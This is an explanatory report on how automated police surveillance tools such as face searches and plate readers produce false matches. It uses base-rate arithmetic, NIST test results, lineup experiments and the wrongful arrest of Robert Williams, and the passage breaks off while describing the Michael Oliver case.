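# Errors in Surveillance Technology Used by Cities and Counties, and Who Bears Them

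## What the tools do and what counts as an error

Police departments, sheriffs' offices and school districts in the United States use automated surveillance tools to decide where to send officers and whom to stop, question or arrest. The main ones are face searches, license plate readers, gunshot detectors, weapon-spotting cameras and software that predicts crime. Each takes in a photograph, a sound or a file of records and points to a person, a vehicle or a place, and then a person decides how to respond. According to Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*, agencies have worked this way for decades, but the speed, scope and complexity of the tools are changing.

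### The tools

A *face search* compares a photo of an unknown person, the *probe image*, with a large collection of photos of known people, the *gallery*. The probe image is often a still from a shop's security camera, and the gallery usually holds booking photos or driver's license photos. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, measures how close the probe's numbers are to those of every gallery photo, and returns a *candidate list* of the most similar photos in ranked order, each with a *similarity score*. The score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the photos show the same person. A *false match* is a result that points to someone other than the person in the probe image. Even a good result is only an *investigative lead*, which means it may justify further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest. Some British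 police forces also run the comparison live, using cameras to scan a crowd and software to check each passing face against a watchlist.

A *plate reader* photographs passing vehicles, converts the license plates to text and checks them against a *hot list*, the plates that police have marked as stolen or wanted. *What We Know* (Seets 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, traces the technology to the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s, where it was used in terrorism investigations. Detectives also search stored images from networked readers, which can show where a car has been over days or weeks. Sudden stops result from the live checks against the hot list. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), an alert in Los Angeles appears on the patrol car's computer without immediately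 giving the reason the plate is listed, so officers have to look it up. They then often make a *high-risk stop*, in which they call for backup and order people out of the car, often at gunpoint.

Gunshot detectors are microphones on lamp posts and buildings. According to *Gunshot Detection*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, when a loud noise reaches several sensors, software compares it with the acoustic signature of a gunshot and uses the differences in arrival time to locate it. (Sound travels roughly 340 meters a second, so a sensor 340 meters farther away picks up the bang a second later.) At ShotSpotter, the largest vendor, people then listen to the recording and decide whether it is gunfire. An *unconfirmed alert* is one where officers arrive and find no casings, damage or witnesses. It may be false, or the shooter may have picked up the casings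 and left.

Weapon-spotting cameras use software to check live video for shapes that resemble a gun. The software sends an alert, usually with the image attached, to a reviewer, school staff or police.

Predictive tools produce maps or lists. A map marks the blocks where the software estimates that crime is most likely in the coming hours or days, based on the type, place and time of past crimes. PredPol, a well-known product, relied on the observation that a burglary raises the risk of another nearby. A list ranks people by their estimated chance of committing a crime or becoming the victim of one. Both kinds of output estimate what might happen, so they are harder to mark right or wrong than a license plate reading or a face match. A night without crime on a block doesn't show that the estimate of high risk was wrong.

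### Who buys and runs them

City police and county sheriffs are the main buyers. Plate readers were close to universal among the larger agencies by 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024) cites a federal survey in which nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with 500 or more deputies, and every police department serving more than a million residents, reported using them. School districts buy gunshot detectors and weapon-spotting cameras. Some of the funding is private, such as the donations from homeowners' associations that paid for 49 of the pole-mounted cameras that Los Angeles police use.

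The best recent figure for how widely these tools are used covers only Flock Safety, the leading vendor of plate readers. The United States has more than 100,000 Flock plate readers, according to the crowdsourced map data that Seets analyzed in November 2026. Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) gives the company's own, higher figure of more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. But by August, more than 50 agencies or communities had canceled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras during the year, according to DeFlock, a group that tracks the cameras. No comparable count exists for the other tools. EFF's *Atlas of Surveillance* has more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions and describes even those as the tip of the iceberg.

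### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A *false positive* is an alert or match where there should be none, such as when a detector registers fireworks as gunfire. A *false negative* is a missed event, such as real gunfire that triggers no alert. An operator who makes the detector more sensitive will catch more gunfire but also send officers to more false alarms. The two errors also harm different people. A false negative leaves a victim without help, while a false positive brings armed police, expecting a gunman, to people who have done nothing wrong.

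How likely an alert is to be correct depends on the tool's error rates and on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing it looks for is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one car in 10,000 on the road is stolen. A plate reader flags every stolen car that passes and wrongly flags one innocent car in 10,000. A million cars then pass the reader.

- 100 of them are stolen, and the reader flags all 100.
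- 999,900 are not stolen, and the reader flags about 100 of those as well.

So about half of the 200 alerts are wrong. Yet the system gave the right answer for 999,900 cars out of a million, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.99% accurate. If stolen cars were ten times rarer, the same reader, with the same error rate, would correctly flag 10 stolen cars and still flag about 100 innocent drivers, so about 91% of its alerts would be wrong.

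Real base rates are also low. The California State Auditor (2020) found that 99.9% of the 320 million plate images stored by Los Angeles showed vehicles not on a hot list at the time. The imbalance is even greater in face searches, where a gallery of ten million people contains at most one correct match and may contain none.

### When an alert justifies a stop or an arrest

American courts apply different standards to brief stops and arrests. To stop a driver briefly, an officer needs *reasonable suspicion*, which the Supreme Court describes as "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting that person of breaking the law. To make an arrest, an officer needs *probable cause*, which means facts from reasonably trustworthy sources that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the suspect has committed a crime.

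Reasonable suspicion is a low standard. The leading recent case on plate checks is Kansas v. Glover (2020). A deputy ran a pickup truck's plate, learned that its owner had a revoked license, assumed the owner was driving, and pulled the truck over without checking. The Supreme Court upheld the stop. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that the standard "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, thought the ruling relieved the state of too much of its burden of proof.

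Judged only by its error rate, the hypothetical plate reader is accurate enough to justify a stop, even though half of its alerts are wrong. Courts have declined to put a percentage on probable cause, which an arrest requires, but a 50 percent chance that the car is stolen seems like weak grounds for arresting the driver before anyone has asked them a question.

Justice Kagan added a qualification in Glover that makes base rates relevant again. She wrote that defendants may challenge a stop with statistics, and that an officer's own *hit rate*, the share of such stops that turn out to be right, could be low enough to cancel the suspicion. A defendant can use an officer's hit rate only if someone has recorded the results of those stops.

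This report treats legality and accuracy as separate questions. A *wrongful arrest* here means the arrest of someone who did not commit the crime. Officers can make such an arrest while following every rule, and a court may well find it lawful.

### Careless deployment

Every one of these tools will sometimes be wrong, so an error does not prove that an agency was careless, and a clean record may be luck. A fairer test asks what the agency left undone, in ways that an outsider can check from documents. Five omissions matter most:

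- No local accuracy test. The agency took the vendor's figure and never measured how often the tool fails on its own cameras, streets and residents.
- No written policy, or one with holes in it. The California State Auditor examined four local agencies in 2020, and none had a plate-reader policy that met all the requirements that had been state law since 2016.
- No verification before action. Officers act on the output without an independent check, such as reading the plate again with their own eyes or looking up the record behind the alert. The wording of a policy matters here. Los Angeles requires its officers only to "attempt to verify" an alert before a stop.
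- No correction of stale data. The owner gets the stolen car back, and the plate stays on the hot list because nobody took it off.
- No record of errors. The agency logs its arrests and recovered cars but does not log the stops that came to nothing.

Missing records limit what outsiders can learn more than any other error, because without them nobody can check for the others. Almost no law fills this gap. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 the only American laws requiring reports of AI incidents, in California and (from 2027) New York, covered a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Neither law requires a police department to report that it stopped the wrong driver.

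The remaining evidence is mostly news coverage, and databases built from news favor dramatic cases over routine ones. Mengesha and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound on harm, and the number of known wrongful arrests after face searches should also be treated as a lower bound. They also warn that a rising count can mean more errors, more machines or more reporters. Some counts also mix errors with deliberate misuse. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, lists more than 100 plate-reader incidents, but it includes officers who stalked former partners as well as wrongful stops. It is therefore a poor measure of how often the readers are wrong, though still useful as a list of cases.

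### Three kinds of error

When one of these tools sends police to the wrong person, the fault can lie in the machine, in the data behind it, or in the people who drew the wrong conclusion from a correct output. News reports often confuse these. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* blamed Flock's cameras for 161 false alerts in Los Angeles. But according to the Inspector General's review, the source of that number, the alerts came from patrol-car cameras supplied by another company, Axon. Officers had confirmed that the software read all 161 plates correctly, but the cars were not stolen. The Inspector General pointed to hot lists that nobody had updated in time as one way this happens. A city that changes its camera vendor will still have the same hot lists and the false alerts they cause.

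The third kind of error can occur without any fault in the machine or the data. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes a woman who spent 13 days in jail after a fatal hit-and-run. Police had searched Flock's system for a black Dodge Durango, and she drove one. Nothing in that account suggests that the camera misidentified the car. The mistake was treating a common model in a common color as a particular car.

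All three kinds can arise with every tool. The entries below are illustrations, not actual cases.

| Tool | The machine is wrong | The data are wrong | People misread a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | A stranger ranks above the right person | A gallery photo has the wrong name attached | A detective takes a strong resemblance for an identification |
| Plate reader | The software reads a B as an 8 | The plate of a recovered car is still on the hot list | Police take a car of the right model for the suspect's car |
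| Gunshot detector | Fireworks register as gunfire | The system holds an old position for a sensor | Officers take whoever is nearby for the shooter |
| Weapon-spotting camera | A bag registers as a gun | The training images include mislabeled objects | Police take a security guard's real gun for an attacker's |
| Crime prediction | The formula gives old burglaries too much weight | The records reflect where police patrolled more than where crime happened | Officers take a high-risk block as grounds to suspect everyone on it |

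The worst outcomes tend to require more than one kind of error. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, includes both a Baltimore student whom a camera system wrongly flagged as carrying a gun and a Tennessee grandmother who spent months in jail after a face search. A false match can start a case like hers, but keeping someone in jail for months requires people to accept the match and keep accepting it.

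## How a face search returns the wrong person

A face search can point to an innocent person even when the software works as designed. The software ranks the photos in a gallery by their resemblance to the probe image, so one stranger's photo will always rank above the other strangers' photos. The strength of that resemblance depends on the size of the gallery and the quality of the probe image. The agency's settings determine whether an examiner sees the stranger's photo.

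### The steps of a search

One of the most detailed public accounts of a police face search comes from a lawsuit. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he did not commit, and his lawyers hired Michael King, a face recognition researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, to work out what had gone wrong. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, describes a search in roughly these steps:

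1. An operator chooses the probe image, often a single frame from a security video, and may crop it.
2. The software looks for a face in the image and isolates it. If it finds none, some systems let the operator draw a box around the face or mark the eyes by hand.
3. The software resizes the face to a standard size and may try to enhance it.
4. A neural network converts the face to its list of numbers, called a *template*. The network learned from examples which features to use, and nobody can readily tell what they are.
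5. The software compares this template with the template of every photo in the gallery, which it computed in advance, and gives each pair a similarity score.
6. It ranks the gallery photos by score. Some agencies set a *threshold*, a score below which the software shows nothing. Others have it return a fixed number of photos, however low their scores.
7. An examiner looks through the candidate list, compares the faces by eye, and either picks one as an investigative lead or reports that there is none.

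The examiner's job is hard because everyone on the candidate list was selected for resembling the person in the probe image, and a longer list makes it harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Australian government face examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 photos. With longer lists, the examiners raised more false alarms and found the right person less often.

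### Why some systems always return someone

Without a similarity threshold, the software returns the same number of photos in every search, even if none is a close match. If a user requests the ten most similar photos and the culprit isn't in the gallery, all ten show somebody else.

In *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, King (2023) searched for his own face in a collection of mugshots that did not include him. He used two probe images and looked at the top ten candidates for each. The best scores were 0.34 and 0.37, while a likely match in that software scores above 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would have correctly returned no candidates.

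The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main public tests of face recognition software. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100% when the system returns a fixed number of candidates and the person is not in the gallery of photos being searched. The examiner, who also makes mistakes, is then the only protection against a false match.

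Agencies do have a reason to work without a threshold. If the probe image is poor, even the culprit's own photo may score too low to pass one. Agencies that use a threshold can also lower it when they find nothing. Grother illustrates this with Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches. In the example, a search with the threshold at 45 returns no one. The operator then lowers it to 42 and gets two leads, though the faces and their scores have not changed.

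### The arithmetic of a large gallery

Even a strict threshold lets some strangers through if the gallery is large enough. Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold, and let *N* be the number of people in the gallery. If the culprit is not among them, then:

- expected number of false matches = *Nf*
- probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

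The second formula starts from the chance that a search produces no false match. Each stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − *f*, so all *N* stay below it with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Suppose that *f* is one in a million, about the rate Apple claims for Face ID. That rate is very good for unlocking a phone, because the phone compares each face only with its owner's. A police search compares a face with every photo in the gallery. The table treats each photo as a different person.

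| Photos in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 49 million | 49 | Almost 100% |

The last row uses the size of the gallery that the Michigan State Police searched in the Williams case. With these numbers, the chance of getting no false match is about 1 in 2 sextillion (a 2 followed by 21 zeros).

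The second formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that *f* is the same for each, but neither is true in real galleries. Michigan has only about ten million residents, so many people must appear in the gallery several times, and someone whose old license photo resembles the culprit will often have a newer one that does too. Relatives also look alike, and twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, according to Grother. False matches therefore come in clusters, which makes a search with none more likely than the formula suggests. But with 49 false matches expected, an empty list would be likely only with a great deal of clustering. The first formula doesn't require independence, only the right average for *f*, which also varies with race, sex and age.

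An agency can respond by setting a much higher threshold. To keep false positives to 3 in 1,000 searches of a gallery of 12 million people, it would need a false match rate of about one in 4 billion. The best software can come close to this with good photos. But a threshold that high also excludes some true matches, and more of them as the probe image gets worse.

Larger galleries also contain closer lookalikes. The top-ranked stranger in a gallery of 49 million will usually look more like the culprit than the top-ranked stranger in a gallery of 500. Argueta and colleagues measured this with mugshots of Black men. The average similarity between the probe image and the top-ranked stranger was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 photos, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. They used only eight probe faces, and the difference between the two smaller galleries could be due to chance, but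 earlier research they review points the same way. Pangelinan and colleagues found that adding people to a gallery raises strangers' similarity scores but leaves those of true matches largely unchanged, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Police want large galleries because they are more likely to include the culprit. But when the culprit isn't in the gallery, searching a larger one returns a wrong person who looks more like the culprit.

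### Why a "93 percent match" is not a 93% chance of guilt

Police sometimes report a similarity score as a percentage, such as the 93 percent match in the case of Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida wrongly arrested. But the score measures only resemblance, on a scale the vendor chose. Grother gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms matched them strongly, one with a score of 6,803.72 and the other with 0.4118. A 2014 algorithm gave the same pair 0.562 and failed to match them. A vendor can rescale any of these scores to run from 0 to 100, but that only makes them look like probabilities.

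Suppose an agency did know what its scores meant, and knew that only one stranger in a million would score as high against this probe image as the suspect does. In a gallery of 49 million different people, about 49 strangers would score that high. If the culprit is in the gallery and also scores that high, the suspect is one of about 50 people, and without other evidence has a 2% chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the chance is zero. The detective cannot tell from the score alone whether the culprit is in the gallery.

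Even if an identification were certain, it would establish only who is in the picture. Whether the picture is also evidence that the person committed the crime depends on what it shows.

### How poor images mislead the software

Researchers often measure the size of a face in an image by the number of pixels between the centers of the eyes. According to King, most of the best freely available networks take a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. Shrinking a larger image to fit does little harm. To enlarge a smaller one, the software estimates the new pixels from their neighbors, which adds no information about the person's face.

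As resolution falls, the scores of true matches drop toward those of strangers. Vendors told King that they could reliably process faces with 35 pixels between the eyes if everything else was nearly ideal, and that below this the risk of a false match rises significantly. Very small images can also raise strangers' scores. In one of Grother's examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a photo of a different person. So a threshold that lets through one stranger in a million on good photos may let through many more on bad ones.

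Other flaws add to the problem:

- **Angle.** As a face turns to the side, the software misses more true matches and also makes more false ones.
- **Lighting.** King and his colleague Kevin Bowyer found that two photos get a lower similarity score if the face is much brighter in one than in the other. Shadows also hide features.
- **Obstruction.** A cap can hide the forehead, hairline and eyebrows, leaving the software less to compare.
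- **Copies of copies.** If an officer photographs a monitor with a phone, the picture can pick up glare, distortion and patterns from the screen's own pixels, on top of whatever detail the security camera had already lost. Scans cause similar trouble. In the case of Nijeer Parks, whom police in New Jersey wrongly arrested, the probe image came from a PDF scan of a fake driver's license.

These flaws often occur together, and King says their combined effect is worse than the effect of any one alone. He proposes a *quality gate*, a filter that rejects images before the search starts if they are too small, dark or blurred. Commercial systems usually include one, but the agency can turn it off.

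### NIST's accuracy results

On good photos, the best software is extremely accurate. NIST (2019) already found that leading algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches, in a gallery of 12 million people and with good portraits. More recent results include the following:

- In July 2024, NEC's software missed the right person in 0.15% of searches while keeping false positives to 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024).
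- In March 2025, an algorithm from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots. It came only 11th in that category, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.
- In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million people. It did not give its error rate for mugshots, but said that its errors in a test with visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

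A detective cannot tell from any of these figures how likely a lead from a surveillance still is to be right. The 99.93% covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. In that test, as in many police searches, the software had no threshold and returned a candidate every time, so it would also have returned one for a person who was not in the gallery. NIST's separate ranking for identification limits false positives to 3 in 1,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*, but it does so with a threshold, which many police searches lack.

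The photos also differ in resolution. King reports that in one set of NIST tests the mugshots averaged 113 pixels between the eyes and the webcam images 38. He estimates 17 to 20 for the probe image in the Williams case, and in 2023 he knew of no large-scale test of images that small. NIST has also run tests with video. Its report *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* describes a contest in which companies competed to match faces cropped from video frames against 691,282 portraits. But software has improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to current products.

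Because algorithms have improved, the latest ranking may not describe the one a police department uses. Grother lists old algorithms as a risk in themselves and advises agencies to update regularly. One of the two algorithms in the Williams search dated from about 2011.

Some evidence suggests that current software works well on poor images. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in full profile, though other difficult photos still failed. The test covered only one man's face, and he was in the gallery, but it suggests that a poor still can be worth searching if police treat a low-scoring match as weak evidence. NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too low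 to distinguish from a false match.

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has few quality problems. Even then he makes exceptions, such as for twins. A police department can't check most of these conditions from a ranking, and NIST advises owners to measure accuracy on their own images. Few such tests have been published for surveillance stills.

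### The arrest of Robert Williams

On October 2, 2018, a man took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He wore a baseball cap, and the store's cameras filmed him from above and never got a clear view of his face. The video was high-definition, but his face occupied only about 43 by 44 pixels.

Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, which had access to a larger gallery. An examiner there chose one, cropped it and searched about 49 million images, including current and expired driver's licenses, state IDs and arrest photos. The system ran two algorithms, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired license photo of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list.

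Even if the thief had been on that list, up to 242 of the 243 candidates would have been wrong, an error rate of 99.6%. Nobody knew whether he was in the gallery. If he wasn't, all 486 photos were false matches.

The search itself gave the police several reasons for doubt. NEC's algorithm returned no photo of Williams. Neither algorithm listed his current license photo, which was also in the gallery. King would have expected it to appear if Williams were the thief. The examiner also sent the image to the FBI's system, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and it returned none. King thinks the image was probably too poor for that system to use.

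The examiner picked Williams by eye. The similarity scores were available, but she testified that examiners do not use them for this comparison. She rated the probe image "poor" and went through a list of 13 facial features. Eight were obscured, mostly by the cap. She noted that the other five (eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair) appeared consistent with Williams's photo. In King's opinion, the image had too little detail to show any feature that would distinguish Williams from other people. A supervisor received the two photos without the rest of the candidate list and approved the match four minutes later.

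King was a paid expert for Williams, so his opinions come from one side of the case. The facts about the search are better supported because they come mainly from police records and sworn testimony.

The report sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Williams, the detective did not ask for the similarity score or the other candidates. He showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had seen only the video, then requested a warrant and wrote that face recognition had come back with "a hit". He did not mention that the hit was an expired license photo or that the image used in the search was blurred and dark.

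Police arrested Williams on his front lawn on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. In the interrogation room, they showed him two pictures from the store's camera and his license photo, according to WITF's *The Computer Got It Wrong* (2020). According to the complaint, officers later admitted the computer had made a mistake. In King's view, however, the software "did what it was configured to do", which was to find people who looked somewhat like the man in the video and leave the rest to human judgment.

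On January 13 the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the county prosecutor apologized and said the case should never have gone ahead on the basis of that investigation. Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. His lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement that changed Detroit's rules.

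## How police and witnesses confirm a false match

The examiner, the supervisor and the security contractor who confirmed Robert Williams as a match all judged whether he looked like the man in the video. His photo was on the candidate list because he somewhat resembled that man.

### Why a lookalike passes the next check

Two pieces of evidence are *independent* if a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Suppose a victim names a neighbor as the attacker, and a laboratory then finds the neighbor's fingerprint on the weapon. If the victim was wrong, the fingerprint would almost certainly not be there, so it is strong evidence that the victim was right. A lineup held after a face search is not independent of the search. When the software makes a mistake, it selects an innocent person who resembles the culprit, and that resemblance makes a witness more likely to pick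 the same person.

A check on a match should be able to clear an innocent lookalike. Looking at the face again often can't do that, but a fingerprint, a time sheet or a phone's location could.

In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, written for Williams's lawyers, the psychologist Kovera (2023) explains how the problem arises in a lineup. Witnesses compare each photo with their memory of the culprit and tend to pick the best match, provided it seems good enough. Detectives ordinarily find a suspect through something other than the face, such as a tip. If that suspect is innocent and the fillers are well chosen, the suspect should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness who guesses has about one chance in six of picking the suspect. But the software had selected Williams from millions of photos, while the detective took the fillers from "photos that we had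 saved", so Williams was very probably the best match of the six.

A false match also means the culprit is missing from the lineup. A New Jersey appeals court made this point in 2023, according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, another person Detroit police wrongly arrested. Witnesses should then pick nobody, but they often fail to do so. Kovera cites records of nearly 17,000 real witnesses, in which almost 40% of those who picked someone picked a filler.

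Witnesses make more mistakes if they think the police have already found the culprit. In a 1981 experiment, researchers staged vandalism in front of students and then showed them a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% of the students picked somebody, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be. The contractor in the Williams case knew that face recognition had produced a suspect. She held a still from the video as she looked at the lineup, and she took seven minutes to decide. In the studies Kovera reviews, the cutoff that best separated quick, mostly accurate picks from slow, mostly inaccurate ones was never more than 36 seconds.

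An officer who compares two photos side by side doesn't have to rely on memory, but can still confirm a false match. Kovera describes an experiment in which people tried to find a live person in a set of ten photos. When the person was not in the set, 37.8% of those who had the person in front of them picked someone anyway, compared with 20.5% of those working from memory.

### The lineup experiment

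In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published what they call the first experiment on whether searching a larger gallery makes a witness more likely to pick the wrong person. They recruited 104 people at the University of Notre Dame, mostly or entirely students, and gave each person six lineups, all for different "culprits".

Participants first studied a photo of the culprit. They then sorted eight more photos into pictures of him and pictures of men who looked like him, and could not continue until they got them right. After a one-minute break, they saw six lineup photos one at a time, answered yes or no to each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

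Each culprit's lineups had the same five fillers and differed only in the suspect's photo. In some, that was a different photo of the culprit. In the others, it showed an innocent lookalike whom face recognition software had ranked first in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photos.

| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Average confidence in a pick |
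|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% | 7.46 |
| Lookalike from 500 photos | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% | 5.80 |
| Lookalike from 5,000 photos | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% | 5.44 |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 photos | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% | 6.18 |

Participants picked the lookalike from the smallest gallery in 8.17% of lineups, only slightly more often than the average filler (about 6.4%). They picked the lookalike from the largest gallery in 20.19% of lineups, compared with about 8.5% for the average filler. When the lineup included the lookalike from the largest gallery, participants picked someone 62.5% of the time, which was not significantly less than the 69.6% for lineups that contained the culprit.

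Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses surer of their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average confidence was significantly higher for the largest gallery than for the 5,000-photo gallery, but not significantly higher than for the 500-photo one. The averages also cover every pick, including fillers, so they don't show how sure participants were about the lookalike. Participants were clearly most confident when the culprit was present, but a detective with one witness would struggle to tell a confidence rating of 6 from a 7. According to Kovera, high confidence is a good sign of accuracy only when police run the lineup properly, which includes ensuring the suspect does not stand out.

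The experiment has several other limits. All eight culprits were Black men, and all the photos were mugshots. The participants had studied each face at leisure a minute earlier, whereas real witnesses may have seen the culprit for a few frightened seconds months before. The jump at 24,000 is based on 21 picks in 104 lineups. The earlier release of the photo collection had too few suitable photos for the largest gallery, so that gallery came from a later release. Differences between the releases may explain part of the jump.

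The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, because real cases could be better or worse than the experiment. They could be worse because police galleries can be thousands of times larger, and because a detective's saved photos may not be as close lookalikes as the experiment's fillers, which the software selected. They could be better because police examiners can reject a poor match before it gets into a lineup. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because in a large gallery all the top candidates look more like the culprit.

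### What a pick is worth

The experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how much a lineup pick should raise suspicion. The calculation is this author's, not Argueta and colleagues'. It divides the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect by the chance that the witness picks an innocent one:

- lookalike from 500 photos: 54.90 / 8.17 ≈ 6.7
- lookalike from about 24,000 photos: 54.90 / 20.19 ≈ 2.7

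By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after the pick equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty based on the other evidence, which is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 6.7 raises the odds to 6.7 to 9, a probability of about 43%, while a ratio of 2.7 raises them to 2.7 to 9, or about 23%.

| Chance of guilt before the pick | After a pick, gallery of 500 | After a pick, gallery of about 24,000 |
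|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 5% |
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 50% | 87% | 73% |

The 2% row is the earlier example, in which the suspect was one of about 50 equally good matches in a gallery of 49 million. After a witness picks that suspect, the chance of guilt is still only about 5%, and a real gallery that large might well yield a closer lookalike, which would lower the ratio. The pick is worth much more in the last row because in that case the police already have other evidence.

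These percentages are only illustrations. The 2.7 comes from comparing lineups that different participants saw, with partly different culprits, and small changes in the number of picks would change it. The starting chance is also hard to know. Kovera cites research showing that police often overestimate it when little evidence connects a suspect to the crime.

### Examiners who check the software's match

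For more than a decade, researchers have tested how well examiners choose from candidate lists. In 2015, White and colleagues gave professional examiners a photo and the eight most similar passport photos from a gallery of more than a million. As Argueta and colleagues summarize it, the examiners found the right person about 70% of the time. The ACLU, citing White, gives a worse figure, an average error rate of 50% among people who review candidate lists.

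That 2015 experiment used software from before deep learning. Clothier and colleagues found in 2024 that newer algorithms make the reviewer's job harder because they fill the candidate list with closer lookalikes. Reviewers find the right person less often when that person is on the list, and wrongly pick someone more often when that person isn't.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) report a similar side effect of stricter thresholds in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*. They collected pairs of photos of different people that four commercial algorithms had scored as matches, and sorted them by the strictest threshold each pair could pass. They then showed each of 801 untrained volunteers nine of these false matches and three true matches, and asked whether each pair showed one person or two.

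The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest group, which passed a threshold that lets through one pair of strangers in 1,000 but failed one that lets through one in 10,000. They accepted 21% in the strictest group, which passed at one in 100,000 but failed at one in a million. They also recognized only 67% of the true matches. Some algorithms' false matches fooled people almost twice as often as others', although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

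A strict threshold is still worth having. Between the loosest and strictest groups, the software's false match rate falls about a hundredfold, while the share of false matches that people accept rises about two and a half times. For a gallery of a given size, far fewer errors should get past both the software and the reviewer. But an agency can't assume that a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten at one threshold will do the same at another.

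Police examiners might do better or worse than these volunteers. Many have training, which should help, and Edakoth and colleagues deliberately used the hardest pairs in each group. But the volunteers had sharp, well-lit photos and compared two faces at a time instead of going through a long list. Police examiners also know what the software decided, which the volunteers didn't, and may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output and stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

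### Five arrests

Court papers and news reports give fairly detailed accounts of how police confirmed a match in five wrongful arrests. These cases are public because they went wrong, so they show how such checks fail but not how often they do.

**Nijeer Parks.** In January 2019, a suspected shoplifter at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, handed officers a fake Tennessee driver's license and fled by car. CNN (2021) reports that two witnesses said the photo on the license matched the man they saw. Their statements made the photo reasonable to use as a probe image but were not evidence against Parks, because police had not yet run the search that led to him. After the search, an officer who had seen the suspect looked at the match and said it fit his memory, according to Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*.

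According to the ACLU of New Jersey, the detective told the judge that he had compared the license photo with a known photo of Parks and that "it is the same person". The group also says police ignored Parks's alibi. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, write that police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

**Michael Oliver.** In May 2019, a young man in a red hoodie snatched a phone from a Detroit teacher who knew him and was filming a crowd outside the school where he taught. This account comes from Robinson, McNeal and Kuhn's *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021), which Oliver's lawyers filed. The case later settled, so no court ruled on these claims.

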